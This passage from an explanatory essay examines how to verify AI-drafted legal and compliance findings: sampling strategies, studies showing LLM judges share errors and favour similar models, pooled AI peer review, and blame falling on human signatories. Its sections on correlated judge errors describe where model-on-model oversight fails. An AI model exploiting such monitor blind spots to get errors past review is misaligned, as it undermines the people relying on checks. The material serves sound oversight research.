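The time savings in the Los Angeles experiment depended on the kind of question. Students confirmed the date of a debtor's last payment 34% faster with the assistant, because it took them to the right page. The saving on the chain of title, which needs more reasoning, was 18% and could have been due to chance. Worledge and colleagues suggest using such assistants where people can verify an answer faster than they could find it themselves.

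A legal citation is the standard example of something that can be checked objectively, because two competent people who look up the case will agree on whether it exists. A firm can therefore give the task to a junior employee, or partly to software, and test how well they do it. Princeton CITP found that AI agents are getting better at checking citations but remain imperfect, and that neither they nor people without a lawyer can verify opinions they cannot open. The researchers want courts to consider making all the official reports free.

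A judgement can't be looked up in a source, so somebody has to make it again from the evidence and see whether they reach the same conclusion. A practitioner quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Law Firms Grapple With Hallucinated Legal Logic, Shadow AI* says that "a hallucinated legal theory passes every cite check".

Real citations can even make a reviewer more likely to accept a wrong judgement. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer with its sources. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the cited sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least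 one source seemed to support it.

These are small numbers, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions in the second group may have been harder. But the result fits what happens when a reviewer checks only the sources. Suppose a model finds that recruiters have adequate control over the CV screener, and cites the right article of the EU AI Act and a real page of the documentation. A reviewer who opens both links has checked the citations, but to check the finding, the reviewer has to watch a recruiter try to set a score aside. Even then, a second reviewer might disagree, as the legally trained experts in AIReg-Bench did.

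Asking a model to improve a judgement that a person has already made can weaken it. In a randomised study of about 100 law students, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, students with weak memos often improved them with AI, but students who began with stronger analyses sometimes made them worse.

### An invented example: 200 findings, 8 of them wrong

Most firms will not redo every judgement, so they check a sample. In a hypothetical example, a model drafts 200 findings about an AI system, and 8 of them are wrong. A reviewer checks 20 at random and, on a generous assumption, recognises every error among them.

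The chance that all 20 are sound is

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (173/193) ≈ 0.42

with one fraction for each wrong finding. The reviewer therefore has about a 58% chance of meeting at least one error. On average they meet 0.8 of an error, since they read a tenth of the findings. If they correct what they find and stop, about 7 of the 8 stay in the report.

Finding an error is more useful as a signal to keep reading. If the reviewer reads the remaining 180 findings after finding any error, the average number of errors left falls to 3.4. That average is misleading, though, because the report ends up with either no errors or all eight. The reviewer would have to read 62 findings first to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

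Now suppose that 20 of the 200 findings are consequential. They settle the risk class, say, or decide whether a requirement is met. Three of these are wrong, and the other five errors are in minor findings such as the date of a document. A reviewer who reads exactly those 20 does the same amount of work as before and gets a very different report:

| Method | Findings read, on average | Consequential errors left, on average | All errors left, on average |
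|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at random, correct and stop | 20 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| 20 at random, read the rest after any error | 124 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| The 20 consequential findings, correct and stop | 20 | 0 | 5 |

The random sample has a 73% chance of missing all three consequential errors. A reviewer who reads the consequential findings first removes all three, and finding three errors in 20 would be a strong reason to read the rest. The method helps even if errors are no more common among consequential findings. If errors were spread evenly, the reviewer would find 0.8 of an error on average, the same as with a random sample, but the remaining errors would all be minor.

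The method depends on choosing the right 20 findings. If the model ranks its own findings, a misjudged risk class could end up among the minor ones. A small random sample of the remainder is still worth reading because it gives an estimate of the error rate, which a hand-picked set can't. Neither method can catch omissions, such as a finding on profiling that the model never wrote, because they are not among the 200 findings.

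The example's weakest assumption is that the reviewer recognises every error, given how the doctors and radiologists performed. If the reviewer recognises only half of the errors they read, the chance of catching at least one in a random sample of 20 findings drops from 58% to 34%. A firm can measure the share of errors its reviewers recognise by slipping in a few findings it knows to be wrong and counting how many they flag.

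If reviewers recognised half of the errors, the targeted check would also leave one or two consequential errors. Consequential findings may well be the hardest to review, because they are more likely to be judgements than lookups. A firm should probably use the time it saves by reading fewer findings to redo these properly.

### Why a second model can miss the same errors

A second model can inexpensively check all 200 of the first model's findings. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. If each is wrong on 8% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.64% (0.08 × 0.08). If they always fail on the same questions, both will be wrong on 8%, and the second model will catch none of the first's errors while its agreement gives false reassurance.

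Agreement between good models is weak evidence of independence or of its absence. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance alone. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that, like kappa, allows for chance:

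k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models are right or wrong together on 91% of questions, k is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. The paper's version of the measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers by 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the model being marked. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Choosing a judge from another company therefore does not remove this bias if the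 two models are similar. The researchers also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more similar as capability increased.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models give the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

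Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. Here too the models tended to err in the same direction. If a CV screener runs on one language model and the provider tests it with another, the second may underrate the same applicants and so mark the screener's rankings as correct.

The same study shows how shared errors distort a judge's marks. A judge marks a mistake as correct if it would make the same mistake, so judges overrate models weaker than themselves. They underrate stronger models because they cannot give credit for right answers to questions they would get wrong. This underrating makes it harder to use an older, trusted model to check a newer one.

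### Current models as judges

These models date from 2025 or earlier. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, repeated the exercise with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model chose the better of two responses, and the researchers compared its choices with reference answers. On 400 pairs from a general test, the models were 91% to 93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

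A correlation of 0.56 implies that when one of two such judges is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. If that rate held for the invented report, a second model would accept about five of the eight wrong findings and flag three.

Majority voting also helps less than one would expect. If three judges with 92% accuracy made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time, but the actual figure was 93.3%. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the judges averaged 71% accuracy and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time, compared with about 80% if their errors had been independent.

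Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

The three leading models are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten smaller open-weight judges, which have a lower correlation of about 0.21, are equivalent to about 3.5. This number measures how much independent information a panel contains, not how accurate it is. On the general test, adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the three leading models alone still voted more accurately. On the safety dataset, the mixed panel did best.

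In this study, models from different companies were about as correlated as models from the same company. Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models built for scoring. The language models repeated nearly all of one scoring model's confident errors, even at high effort.

The overlap between models' errors varies with the task. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between typical human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while several other models were almost interchangeable. That sample is small, and no one has measured the overlap on compliance findings. A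 firm that tests models on its past files could measure it at the same time.

### Pooling what several models find

Some newer results look more favorable to second models. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they caught 93.

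This is compatible with the studies of judges, because the systems were doing a different task. A vote keeps only what most judges agree on, while pooling keeps everything that any of them notices, so another reviewer can only add to the list. Pooling also keeps every false alarm, and Litvak did not measure how many there were. If the pooled list contains 93 real errors and 400 false alarms, a person has to sort them and may tire before reaching an important error.

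The choice of model also affects how many errors are caught. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The three strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while the open-weight reviewers missed more than 95% of errors, even blatant ones.

All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions, where the researcher had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Compliance documents can fail in the same way, by leaving out a bad test result or the rule on profiling. A second model that only rereads the draft has little evidence that something is missing. One that also has the test logs, or a separate list of everything the law requires, can at least compare the draft with them. Giving the second model different evidence probably helps more than choosing one from a different company.

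### The moral crumple zone

If neither people nor models reliably catch the errors, it may be unfair to hold the signatory responsible for them. The best-known name for this worry is Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. The term compares a person who absorbs the blame to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of EPIC, an ethnographers' organisation (not the privacy group).

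Software flies a modern airliner for most of its journey, but American regulations make the pilots responsible for it throughout. When something goes wrong, they may take the blame for a system they only partly controlled, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016).

Lawyers who file invented cases fit this description badly. They chose to use the model, had days to check its output, and could have looked up every citation. Lenden Webb fits it slightly better, since he paid a fine and the supplier that had reassured him paid nothing, but reading the letter was entirely within his control.

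The worry is more serious when the reviewer must check judgements or large volumes of work. A Meta manager who certifies thousands of automated privacy reviews cannot redo them, and neither can a compliance officer who has two days to sign off 200 findings and no access to the software. Employers can put such a person at the end of an automated process precisely so that someone's name is on the form. The trial in Pakistan suggests that a competent, trained reviewer in this position will accept a good share of the wrong answers and later be blamed for not noticing them.

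### Liability as a reason to demand workable checks

But people who are held responsible for an error have a strong reason to refuse work they cannot check. They can demand the test logs, more time or a shorter report, or decline to sign. If the law excused them because checking was hard, employers and suppliers would have less reason to make it easier. In *AI Output*, Hom (2026), an internal auditor writing after accounting firms had published hallucinations, asks for verification steps that are "practical, consistent, and effective". Firms are more likely to pay for such steps if going without them also costs money.

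Some evidence supports the reply. After the Kansas patent case, David Cooper's firm adopted a verification policy. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had already encountered fabricated citations said they checked more often. But their checking was self-reported, and careful students may simply notice more fabrications.

There is also evidence that penalties do not reliably prevent errors. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court not to cite invented cases again, then cited more in the next sentence. Sanctions have been in the news since 2023, but such incidents have continued. Someone who fears blame may also spend time documenting that they reviewed every finding, which leaves less time to review any of them well.

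The reply works for people who have the power to insist. A partner can delay a filing, and a provider's chief executive can postpone a product launch. Michael Doell, the associate who tidied up a senior lawyer's draft in Kansas, had no such power, and the judge was right to punish him least. It would be reasonable to ask whether any signatory had the time, access and authority to find the error. Blaming a signatory who had all three is fair and may do some good. Otherwise, the responsibility should move up to whoever designed the process and set the deadline.

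The EU AI Act already places most of the liability on the company by fining it, so the employee who signs the assessment is less exposed than an American lawyer. That employee also has less personal reason to insist on another week of testing, and has to hope that the company, which faces the fine, will agree to it.
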